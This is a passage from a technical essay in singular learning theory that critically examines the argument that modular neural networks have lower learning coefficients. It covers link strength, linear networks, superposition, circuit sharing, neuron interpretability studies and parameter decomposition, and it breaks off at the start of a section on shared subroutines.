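Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves the sum rule in a few lines. The total posterior weight before normalization is the integral of $e^{-nL}$ over the parameters, and for large $n$ it shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. When the loss is a sum over separate parameters, the integral is a product:

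$$\int\!\!\int e^{-n(L_1+L_2)}\,d\theta_1\,d\theta_2 = \int e^{-nL_1}\,d\theta_1 \int e^{-nL_2}\,d\theta_2$$

Multiplying powers of $n$ adds their exponents. The multiplicities combine as $m_1 + m_2 - 1$. For a simple check, Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, calculates the coefficient of $x^2+y^2+z^2$ by a different method and gets 3/2, which is three times the 1/2 for a single square. (Real log canonical threshold is the algebraic geometers' name for the learning coefficient.)

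Connecting two modules can raise the effective count. Suppose that a parameter $a$ in the first module sets an internal variable that nothing else uses, and a parameter $c$ in the second multiplies an internal signal that is always zero. Both parameters are free. Now let the first variable supply that signal through a link of weight 1, and suppose that $a = c = 0$ and the correct contribution to the output is zero. The link adds $ac$ to the output and $a^2c^2$ to the loss. The values of $(a, c)$ that minimize the loss previously filled the plane, but now they form a cross made of the lines $a = 0$ and $c = 0$, and the effective count rises from 0 to 1.

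### Modules joined by a few variables

Useful modules usually have to exchange something. A mediating variable is an activation inside one module that affects the other. Suppose that the first module contains $k$ of them, $v_1$ to $v_k$, and that influence runs only from the first module to the second. The only free directions in the first module that are guaranteed not to interact with the second are those that leave every mediating variable unchanged on every training input. Bushnaq and colleagues isolate these directions with a constrained loss:

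$$L_{1,C}(\theta_1) = L_1(\theta_1) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_x \big(v_i(\theta_1,x) - v_i(\theta_1^*,x)\big)^2$$

Here $\theta_1^*$ are the trained parameters. The extra terms penalize any change to a mediating variable, even if the first module's own output stays the same. Adding a penalty can raise the learning coefficient but never lower it, and each additional independent mediating variable will generally raise it further. The module has to preserve one quantity per mediating variable, so a narrow interface in Wentworth's sense, with two variables rather than 50, imposes fewer constraints. If the modules influence each other, the second module needs a constrained loss as well.

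Bushnaq and colleagues state that, with the cross-module parameters fixed at their trained values, the effective parameter count of the whole network is twice the sum of the coefficients for $L_{1,C}$ and $L_2$. That sum is actually an upper bound on the network's learning coefficient. For example, a first module might compute $v = ax$ and pass it through a link of weight 1 to a second module that multiplies it by $b$, with $a = b = 1$ after training. Preserving $v$ fixes $a$ and contributes 1/2. Given $v$, preserving the output fixes $b$ and contributes another 1/2, so the sum is 1. But doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output $abx$ unchanged. The actual loss is proportional to $(ab-1)^2$, whose coefficient is only 1/2.

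The constrained loss rules out changes to the first module that the second could have undone. Linking the modules therefore removes some free directions inside them, but it can also create others that involve both. The argument covers only the removed directions.

### What a weak link costs

Links in real networks vary in strength. If a mediating variable reaches the other module through a weight $w$, then changing the variable by $\delta$ raises the loss by about $w^2\delta^2$. Keeping this below $\epsilon$ requires $\delta^2 < \epsilon/w^2$, so a weaker link lets the variable drift further. Bushnaq and colleagues then assume that the constraints are independent and that each one would remove the same number of free parameters, $\gamma$, if its link had weight 1. The cost of a link is

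$$\text{cost}(w) = \gamma\left(1 - 2\,\frac{\log w}{\log \epsilon}\right)$$

for weights between $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and 1, and zero for anything weaker. They call this a rough approximation, since constraints in practice are rarely independent.

At a loss scale of 0.0001, which corresponds to about ten thousand data points, links below 0.01 add nothing to the learning coefficient, and a link of 0.1 adds half as much as a link of 1. Because the contribution depends on the logarithm of the link's weight, halving a link of 1 reduces its contribution by only 15%. With a million data points, the cutoff falls to 0.001, and every link between 0.001 and 1 adds more than it did before.

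| Link weight | Cost at ε = 0.0001 | Cost at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ | γ |
| 0.5 | 0.85γ | 0.90γ |
| 0.1 | 0.50γ | 0.67γ |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.33γ |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Bushnaq and colleagues present this as a change in the effective parameter count, which they define from the slope of log volume against log loss scale, but the formula measures the total volume lost. Suppose that a single parameter $v$ between −1 and 1 sets the mediating variable, so that a link of strength $w$ gives a loss of $w^2v^2$. The fraction of the range within tolerance is then $\sqrt{\epsilon}/w$. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, that is 0.01 for a link of 1 and 0.1 for a link of 0.1. Two independent links of 0.1 leave $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, the same as one link of 1, as the formula implies. But the fraction shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for any link above the cutoff, however weak, so each such link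 adds 1/2 to $\lambda(\epsilon)$. The two weak links therefore add 1 in total, compared with 1/2 for the strong one.

The discrepancy arises because the derivation treats $\log w/\log\epsilon$ as a constant, whereas in a trained network $w$ stays constant as $\epsilon$ changes. Two links of 0.1 and one of 1 are therefore tied at only one loss scale. At $\epsilon = 0.000001$, the two weak links leave a fraction 0.0001 of the volume and the strong one leaves 0.001. Volume is the right measure of which solution Bayesian learning prefers, because posterior probability depends on the volume at a loss scale of about $1/n$. But the benefit of weak coupling depends on the amount of data, and in the limit that defines $\lambda$, a link of any nonzero strength counts as much as a strong one.

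The logarithm also suggests looking for modules by dividing the network into groups so that the summed logarithms of the link strengths between groups, measured relative to the cutoff, are as small as possible. In the Local Interaction Basis experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues scored each link by the logarithm of its strength relative to the weakest link the network needed for high accuracy, then passed the scores to a standard clustering algorithm. They used this fast approximation because the ideal method, counting how many variables one must remove to disconnect two groups, required too much computation. Even in the hand-picked modular addition network, where the method roughly separated the frequencies, they had to adjust the algorithm's resolution setting manually. The experiments did not measure whether networks with clearer modules have lower learning coefficients.

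### Weights that have to stay at zero

The discussion so far has kept the cross-module parameters fixed, but training changes them too. In an ordinary dense network, the boundary between two modules consists of many weights that could have been nonzero, and the learning coefficient depends on all of them. If a layer splits into two equal modules, half of its weights are cross-module, and if it splits into ten, 90% are.

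Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not characterized what these parameters add to the effective count, so they "cannot confidently conclude" that better-separated modules reliably lower it. They claim that modularity goes with a lower count "all else equal", but all else is not equal, because separating two modules changes the number of weights that have to be zero.

Moving a cross-module weight by a small amount $u$ changes the outputs by at most an amount proportional to $u$, so it adds at most a term of order $u^2$ to the loss. By the sum rule, each of these weights can raise the learning coefficient $\lambda$ by at most 1/2.

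Letting a parameter vary can also lower $\lambda$. For example, the loss $(a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2-u)^2$ with $u$ fixed at 0 is the fourth power of the distance from the origin in four dimensions, so $\lambda = 1$. When $u$ can vary, it can offset small changes in the other parameters, and $\lambda$ falls to 1/2. A rule called inversion of adjunction excludes such cases for the complex-number version of the coefficient, but Jaudon points out that the rule fails for the real version. The missing term could therefore in principle help the argument or make it fail.

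For a single linear layer, the learning coefficient can be computed exactly, and it is the same whether or not the layer is modular. Suppose the layer has four inputs, four outputs and 16 weights, and the inputs are linearly independent over the training data. The loss is quadratic in all 16 weights, so $\lambda = 8$ whatever map the layer computes. Now suppose the map is block-diagonal, with two modules of two inputs and two outputs each. Each module has four weights, so the modules' coefficients sum to 4. The eight weights between the modules have to stay at zero, like the zero weights in the earlier layer of 100 neurons. Each still adds the full 1/2, as it would if the data fixed it at any other value, so the total is again 8.

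One might object that a single layer has no inside to rearrange. A linear network with two layers of weights does. Suppose that it has four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, for 32 weights. Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the learning coefficient of this kind of network in 2005, and *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes that their result covers every combination of layer widths and rank. (The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output.) Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, reproduce the formula. When all three widths are 4 and the map has rank $r$, it reduces to

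$$\lambda = 8 - \frac{(4-r)^2}{8} \quad \text{for even } r, \qquad \lambda = 8 - \frac{(4-r)^2 - 1}{8} \quad \text{for odd } r$$

This gives a learning coefficient of 8 for ranks 4 and 3, 7.5 for rank 2, 7 for rank 1 and 6 for a map that outputs only zeros. The coefficient depends only on the map's rank. The identity map, which passes each input to its own output and so splits into four perfect modules, has the same coefficient as a rotation that mixes all four inputs into every output.

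An invertible change of input and output coordinates can turn any map into any other map of the same rank, and the two weight matrices can absorb that change. Lau and colleagues proved that an invertible change of parameters leaves $\lambda$ unchanged.

Counting the free directions in the same network supports Byrnes's objection. Two separate modules, each with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, have 16 weights in total and eight free directions. These eight are the freedom Wentworth describes. The other 16 weights, which connect the modules, add eight more free directions and eight effective parameters. The full network therefore has 16 free directions out of 32, the same number as an undivided network of the same size that computes a dense map of full rank.

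Rank does affect the local learning coefficient, but the rank of the map alone does not determine it. For a rank-1 map, the coefficient is 7 at parameter settings where both weight matrices have rank 1, and it is still 8 if either matrix is invertible. The reduction comes from carrying fewer independent variables through the network, which is the low-rank redundancy described in the previous section. In Wentworth's picture, then, the narrow interface between modules seems more likely than their separation to lower the learning coefficient. A bottleneck reduces the number of variables that pass through it even if neither side is a module in any other sense.

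Linear networks are an easy case because every hidden layer can mix its units freely. ReLU neurons can mix only if they fire on the same inputs, so separation might help in ReLU networks in a way it cannot in linear ones. Exact results are scarce. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the calculations from deep linear networks to three-layer ReLU networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that broadly applicable formulas remain largely unknown for most other three-layer networks with smooth nonlinearities, and it supplies upper bounds. An upper bound guarantees a minimum amount of degeneracy, but comparing a modular solution with a dense one also requires a lower bound for the dense one.

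### When interaction adds freedom

In the linear examples, separation does not lower the learning coefficient. In other cases, interaction between parameters creates degeneracy. Lin proves a companion to the sum rule for two losses in separate parameters that are multiplied instead of added. The learning coefficient of the product is the smaller of the two losses' learning coefficients, and if these are equal, their multiplicities add.

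For example, two weights in series with a correct output of zero have the crossing loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ (taking the average of the squared input $x^2$ to be 1), with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. If the same two weights are in separate modules, each with its own output that should be zero, the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, with $\lambda = 1$. When both weights are between −1 and 1, the area with loss below $\epsilon = 0.0001$ is about 0.22 in series and about 0.0003 in separate modules.

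That comparison is a little unfair, because the separate modules must get two outputs right. If the two weights instead act in parallel on a single output, that output is $(w_1 + w_2)x$. Then $\lambda$ is 1/2 for both designs, but the parallel one has $m = 1$ and a low-loss area of about 0.04. The series design's low-loss area is more than five times as large, and the ratio grows slowly as the tolerance tightens. This network has only two weights and computes nothing, so it is weak evidence about large networks. But a trained network may well contain pathways that should contribute nothing, and in such a pathway, setting any one of several weights in series to zero makes the whole product zero.

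For a given set of free directions, the learning coefficient is lower when the directions don't interact. But rewiring a network also changes which free directions exist. For example, two weights in series have two free directions that interact, and this still gives a lower learning coefficient than two weights with separate outputs, which have no free directions.

Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that they knew of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have an advantage in effective parameter count, but multiplied parameters could be one. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggested that a typical loss landscape may contain many more non-modular solutions than modular ones, so modular solutions might not have the larger total volume even if each one has a real advantage. The argument from modules identifies one way in which connections can remove freedom in the parameters, but it doesn't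 establish that modular networks are more degenerate overall.

### Other pressures toward modules

Researchers have found several reasons why some networks become modular, none of which involve the learning coefficient. The clearest evidence is for the effect of penalizing connection length. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used simulated evolution to produce small networks that take eight pixels as input and output whether the left and right halves both contain a target pattern, a task that splits naturally into a left problem and a right problem. They selected networks for performance alone in 50 runs, and in another 50 they also selected, a quarter of the time, for a smaller sum of squared connection lengths.

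After 25,000 generations, the modularity score, which measures how many more connections fall within groups than chance would predict, was 0.42 with the connection penalty and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with a penalty and in none of the others. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of their length, had a similar effect. The penalty also raised modularity somewhat on a task that doesn't split into parts, which was to report whether any four pixels were on.

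Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many with high connection costs and no modularity at all. This supports the worry that non-modular solutions are plentiful. If modular solutions had filled nearly all of the good region, we would expect a search rewarded only for performance to find the left-right split at least occasionally, but it never did in 50 runs. The evidence is weak, because evolution doesn't sample from a Bayesian posterior and the median network in those runs was only 98% accurate.

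*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) later confirmed that a connection cost produces modules and found that it also produces hierarchy. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) cites research in which wiring costs led artificial networks to form modules for particular tasks.

Before the connection-cost experiments, the leading explanation for modules in biology was modularly varying goals, meaning that tasks keep changing but each new task recombines the same subproblems. For example, a network might first have to report whether both halves of its input contain a pattern, and later whether either half does. If it has a separate detector for each half, only the final step needs to change. In simulations by Clune and colleagues, varying goals at their most effective produced about as much modularity as a connection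 cost did, and the two together produced more. The effect was weaker when the goals changed slowly. At least one later attempt to evolve modules this way in small neural networks failed under a wide range of settings, so the effect may depend on details of the experiment.

Modules that arose from connection costs also made networks quicker to adapt. After a switch from "both" to "either", networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for those that had evolved without one. For the reverse switch, the medians were 12 and 222.5. These figures measure how quickly a search gets from one solution to the next, not how much parameter space either solution occupies.

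Whether a network keeps variables apart can also depend on the data. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) call a representation modular when each neuron depends on at most one of the variables behind the data. This definition applies to single neurons and is narrower than the idea of a module with a few outputs. Their networks have nonnegative activations and an energy penalty on large activations and large weights.

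Suppose that two uncorrelated variables each vary around zero and go as low as −1. A neuron that encodes one of them needs a constant offset of 1 to stay nonnegative. An offset requires energy equal to its square, so two separate neurons require $1 + 1 = 2$. A single neuron that encodes the sum needs an offset of 2 if both variables ever reach −1 together, which requires 4. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron requires only 1.44, less than the separate pair. Which representation requires less energy therefore depends on whether the extreme values of the variables occur together. Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact version of this condition for linear networks and built a dataset in which removing a single data point switches the best representation from modular to mixed.

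Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one experiment, a network received an image with one lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the two outputs varied independently, different hidden neurons encoded them. Removing the corner combinations from the data made the neurons mix the two, while removing the diagonal ones did not. The separation also disappeared when Dorrell and colleagues removed the constraints. Ordinary networks have similar constraints, since ReLUs never output negative values and weight decay penalizes large weights. If such a network keeps two variables in separate neurons, the weight penalty and the range of its data may be enough to explain the separation, whatever the network's learning coefficient.

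## What superposition does to the argument from modules

Bushnaq and colleagues begin the argument from modules by assigning every activation direction in a network to one of two modules. This assignment determines which parameters lie inside a module and which connect the two. It is easy to make if the network keeps its variables in separate neurons, but it may be impossible if the network uses superposition, which means storing or computing more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

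A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition in neurons makes them polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two neurons each mix the same two variables, both neurons are polysemantic, but a change of basis can separate the variables. No change of basis can separate three variables in two neurons.

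### Storing features in a shared space

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, each as a direction in the plane at 120° to the other two. To read a feature, the next layer projects the activations onto its direction. If only the first feature is on, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three are correct. If the first two features are both on with strength 1, their readings are each 1/2 instead of 1. This kind of storage therefore works well when features are rarely on at the same time.

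Any two of these directions span the whole plane. A module that uses the first two features therefore uses every activation direction in the layer, leaving none for a module that uses the third. So the premise that each direction belongs to one module fails, even if the modules are unrelated.

Superposition does limited damage to the argument from modules when only storage is in superposition. In a transformer, the shared space is usually the residual stream, the running set of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. Two modules can still compute in separate neurons and use the stream only to pass results along. The overlaps between their features then act as extra links between the modules, and the damage depends on how strong those links are.

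### Learning coefficients of stored features

The best-studied case is a toy model from 2022 that is trained to compress a list of features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) works out exact learning coefficients for a version with six features and two hidden dimensions. Each input turns on one feature, with a strength between 0 and 1. The model has 18 parameters, three for each feature: two set its direction and length in the plane, and one is a bias. In the model's good solutions, the stored features point to the corners of a regular polygon.

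| Solution | Features stored | λ | Effective parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 5 | 8.5 | 17 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 8.5 | 17 | 0.04819 |

These coefficients come from counting free directions. Rotating all the features together changes nothing, so the hexagon has one free direction and 17 effective parameters. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's two coordinates and its bias are also free, because a negative bias keeps the feature's output at zero when any of them change slightly. That leaves 14 effective parameters. In the middle solution, the sixth output is always 1/12, the feature's average value. This solution uses as many effective parameters as storing the feature would, and has a higher loss.

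So an extra feature adds three effective parameters, and fitting six directions into a plane doesn't change that number. The pentagon has the lower λ because it stores fewer features. With enough data, the posterior still favours the hexagon. The model's log loss is half its squared error, so the hexagon's log loss is about 0.0103 lower per data point than the pentagon's. If we ignore constants, this outweighs the difference in λ from roughly 1,000 data points. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed the main predicted transition. They also saw gradient training move in the same general direction, from high loss and low λ to low loss and high λ.

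Overlap can also increase the loss when two features are never on together. The toy model turns on only one feature at a time and could reconstruct every input perfectly with six hidden dimensions, so the hexagon's remaining loss comes entirely from overlap. Its neighboring directions are only 60° apart, and a bias strong enough to suppress the leakage between them also distorts the feature that is on.

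### Circuits that share neurons

In computation in superposition, circuits also share nonlinear units. For example, suppose twelve small circuits each take two inputs that are 0 or 1, and must output 1 only when both inputs are 1. A single ReLU neuron can compute this as $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs. Separate circuits would need twelve hidden neurons, but nine are enough if the circuits share them.

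The nine neurons form a 3×3 grid, and each circuit uses three of them. Three circuits use the rows, three use the columns, and six use the diagonals, which continue from the opposite edge when they run off the grid. Each neuron belongs to four circuits, and no two circuits share more than one neuron. Each neuron adds up the inputs of its four circuits and subtracts 1. Each circuit has an output unit that averages its three neurons, doubles the average, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.

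When both inputs of one circuit are on, its three neurons each output 1, so their average is 1 and the circuit outputs 1. Nine of the other circuits each share one neuron with it, so their averages are 1/3, which is too low to produce any output. The remaining two share no neurons with it and also output nothing, so all twelve outputs are correct.

The design fails when two circuits that share a neuron are fully on together. Their shared neuron then outputs $2+2-1=3$, and the two other circuits that use it output 1 even though all their inputs are off. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a larger construction in which any two circuits also share at most one neuron, and its error calculations depend on that restriction.

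In the grid, the premise about activations fails even inside the computation. Every neuron belongs to four circuits, and the twelve circuits cannot all have independent directions in a nine-dimensional space. The nonzero weights can still be sorted by circuit, because each one carries a signal into or out of only one. Only the nine hidden biases are shared.

We can also count the effective parameters. Suppose no training example turns on the inputs of two circuits at once. A small change to the parameters then affects a circuit's output only when both of its inputs are on, because the thresholds absorb every other small signal. This gives one constraint for each of the twelve circuits, which can be met by adjusting that circuit's own weights, so $\lambda = 12 \times \tfrac12 = 6$. Twelve separate hidden neurons with the same output units also give 6, so sharing neurons does not change the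 circuits' separate freedom. The zero weights are also free, unlike those in the linear layers of the previous section, because a small signal along any of them stays below a threshold.

### How many circuits fit

Nine neurons for twelve circuits is a modest saving. Larger constructions can compute the AND of every pair among $m$ features, with a small error, using a number of neurons that grows as about $m^{2/3}$. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and $m^{2/3}$ is 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. These constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit the number of irrelevant inputs to each neuron.

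*Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea from logic gates to small networks compressed into one large network. It concludes that the number that fit depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. For example, a large network with 1,000 neurons per layer has a million weights between one layer and the next, while a small network with ten neurons per layer has 100. By parameter count alone, up to 10,000 of the small networks could fit. Together they would have 100,000 neurons per layer, compared with the large network's 1,000. The true number of networks that fit would be lower because of noise.

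The first version's calculations for several layers were also incorrect, because noise would have grown too fast from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction in which each circuit uses a small share of the neurons and the main remaining error comes from active circuits interfering with inactive ones. A note added to *Circuits in Superposition* in August 2025 says that the corrections do not change its high-level conclusions very much.

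The number of parameters limits how many circuits a network can hold, even though a neuron can serve many circuits at once. This suggests looking for modules in the weights rather than the neurons. A network close to the limit would need nearly all its parameters to compute its outputs, leaving few directions in which the parameters could change without affecting those outputs. Superposition can therefore reduce degeneracy, because capacity that could have been free may instead hold more circuits.

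### When interference becomes visible

The rule for link strength from the previous section, under which a link below $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ counts as no link at all, gives a rough idea of when interference starts to couple two modules. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/64 in a residual stream 4,096 wide. Suppose this overlap affects the output only when both features are on, which happens on a fraction $p$ of inputs. If a variable in one module changes by $\delta$, the average loss rises by about

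$$p\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt d}\right)^2 = \frac{p\,\delta^2}{d}$$

The overlap thus acts like a link of strength $\sqrt{p/d}$. For a change of order 1, the rise exceeds the loss scale $1/n$ once

$$n \approx \frac{d}{p}$$

If each feature is on for one input in a thousand, independently of the other, then $p$ is one in a million. With $d = 4{,}096$, the coupling becomes visible at about 4 billion data points. This figure is an estimate from the rule, and nobody has measured it. If each token counts as a data point, large language models train on far more than 4 billion, so even this faint coupling would matter.

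The estimate is for a single pair of features. If a variable in one module overlaps with $m$ features in the other, the rises in loss add up and the threshold falls to $d/(mp)$, which is about 4 million data points for 1,000 such features. The estimate also assumes that thresholds remove the leakage whenever the receiving feature is off. The hexagon shows that this can fail when overlaps are large, and the bleeding in *Circuits in Superposition 2* shows that it can fail in a network with many circuits. In both cases interference would become visible with less data.

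On the other hand, training may place features that often occur together at wider angles than chance would. And leakage removes freedom only if the variable was already free. If a module's own output fixes a variable, so that the loss contains $\delta^2$, a leak of strength $w$ changes this term to $(1+w^2)\,\delta^2$, and λ remains 1/2.

Faint links from different variables also add up. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the rule gives a link of strength 0.02 a penalty of $0.15\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the penalty for a link of strength 1, so between six and seven of the faint links equal one strong link. Comparing volumes gives the same result. Each faint link leaves half of its variable's range within tolerance, so six leave 1/64 of the volume and seven leave 1/128, while one strong link leaves 1/100. Two modules may have thousands of variables each, so interference may matter even when every individual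 overlap is small.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference and what they call weight superposition in toy models. Features that communicate through a narrow space have far more connections than there are parameters, so the connections cannot all take their ideal values. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) measures interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream 256 wide. Multiplying out its matrices gives about 331 million virtual weights, each of which is the direct effect of one token, position or feature on another part of the model.

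One of these is clearly a mistake. The strongest virtual weight from the token "IN" on the direct path to the output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It probably exists because the 256-dimensional stream cannot give every pair of tokens an independent connection. Its effect is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from the same token, because other paths usually outweigh it.

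Most virtual weights are similarly weak. The researchers could delete the least effective 70% with a rise in loss of only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of log loss), and 85% with a rise of 0.1. A difference of 0.01 is detectable after about a hundred data points. The researchers estimated the weights' effects over about 537 million tokens, which corresponds to a loss scale of about $2\times10^{-9}$. The rise of 0.01 averages about $4\times10^{-11}$ for each of the 232 million deleted weights, so at that scale their combined effect is easy to detect but the average effect of a single weight is not.

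### Splitting parameters instead of activations

If circuits share neurons but have their own weights, it makes sense to divide the parameters directly. Parameter decomposition tries to write a network's whole parameter vector as a sum of components so that each input needs only a few of them. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that operate on features in superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) developed a successor and applied it to a full, though small, language model.

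Their method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. Each piece reads one direction from the activations and writes to one direction. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which is how the method handles superposition. A second network learns to predict which pieces each input needs. Training reduces the unneeded pieces by varying amounts, in many combinations, and penalizes any resulting change in the output.

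Varying which pieces are deleted together matters for free directions. Suppose two pieces cancel each other on some input. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it. A method that only deletes all the unneeded pieces at once would wrongly treat both as unneeded. Braun and colleagues instead require the output to stay the same throughout a region of parameter space, so their method counts both as needed. This requirement is close to requiring that the free directions on that input do not interact.

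The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between tokens and activations. The method found 9,972 live subcomponents, and each position in a text needed an average of 205 of them (about 2%). Allowing the method up to eight times as many subcomponents did not increase the number it used. In the attention layers, most of the subcomponents that determine where the model attends had weights in every head, so dividing the model by attention head would have split them.

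On any one input, 98% of the live pieces are free, but that doesn't make them free across the whole dataset. A piece that only one input in 10,000 needs still affects the average loss, and its effect becomes visible after roughly 10,000 data points. The size of the decomposition doesn't suggest much redundancy either. A rank-one piece takes about 1,500 or 3,800 numbers to specify, depending on which matrix it belongs to, so the live pieces together take between 15 and 38 million, which is comparable to the 28 million parameters they describe. This comparison doesn't measure λ. The decomposition shows how computation divides among inputs, but it doesn't show that the network has many free directions overall.

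The pieces are also not fully separate. Reducing unneeded pieces by random amounts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84 nats, a difference that eight data points could resolve. When Braun and colleagues searched for the most damaging reductions, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 nats with 20 search steps and 25 nats with 160. The random test is more informative about volume, since a few very damaging combinations may take up little of the region. Even so, a rise of 0.13 nats is far larger than the loss scale of a model trained on billions of tokens.

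### Evidence that neurons are cleaner than researchers believed

Several results from 2026 suggest that sorting activations may work better than the theory of superposition implies. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.) Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these figures preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job.

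The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the standard examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. When Cammarata reduced the network's capacity, its neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. Limited capacity therefore does not always lead to superposition.

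In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Each fact was spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do.

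Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one overwhelmingly important role, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

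inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. Within each of four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Sparsity of this kind doesn't mean that a larger model uses a simpler circuit for each token.

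This evidence makes heavy computation in superposition look less likely in these models' neurons, because it would make most of them polysemantic. The evidence doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream, which all those neurons share. The "utions" weight arises there and would remain even if the neurons on either side were monosemantic.

Even a neuron with one meaning may belong to more than one module. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" when the model recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and again when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is clean by their standard because it contributes the same name both times, but the model uses it to recall two unrelated facts. If modules correspond to tasks, we would still have to assign this neuron to both modules.

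### Modules at a stated loss scale

The useful part of the argument from modules doesn't require sorting activations at all. It requires groups of parameters, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_k$, whose effects on the loss nearly add up:

$$L = L_1(\theta_1) + \dots + L_k(\theta_k) + R(\theta)$$

Here $R$ contains every term that depends on more than one group. If $R = 0$, the posterior weight of the region is the product of one factor for each group, as in the sum rule for separate modules. If $|R| \le r$, the term $e^{-nR}$ changes this product by a factor of at most $e^{nr}$, so the product is still roughly right when $r$ is at most about $1/n$. The bound has to hold wherever most of the posterior weight lies, which includes parameter settings with a loss about $\lambda/n$ above the minimum.

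The grid of nine neurons satisfies this condition even though its circuits share every neuron. If we hold the biases fixed, each circuit's weights form one group, and $R$ is zero for small changes as long as no two circuits are on together. If circuits are on together for a fraction $p$ of the inputs, $R$ is at most of order $p$, so the groups count as modules up to roughly $1/p$ data points but may not beyond that.

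This version of the argument still holds under superposition, but it is weaker than the original. It gives a condition for the freedom in different groups of parameters to add up, but it doesn't establish that a network with such groups has more freedom than one without them. There is no sign of such an advantage in the hexagon or the grid, since each stored feature or circuit adds its own effective parameters. This version also makes modularity depend on the loss scale. The subcomponents of Braun and colleagues' language model may be good modules at a loss scale of 0.1, but they would count as modules for a Bayesian learner with a billion data points only if their remaining interactions changed the loss by no more than about $10^{-9}$.

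## Shared subroutines and the size of the basin

The freedom in different groups of parameters may add up, but that alone is no reason to expect much freedom in any group. Reuse could be a reason, because a network that reuses a circuit doesn't need extra copies of it, and the parameters those copies would have occupied may be free to vary.

### What sharing saves

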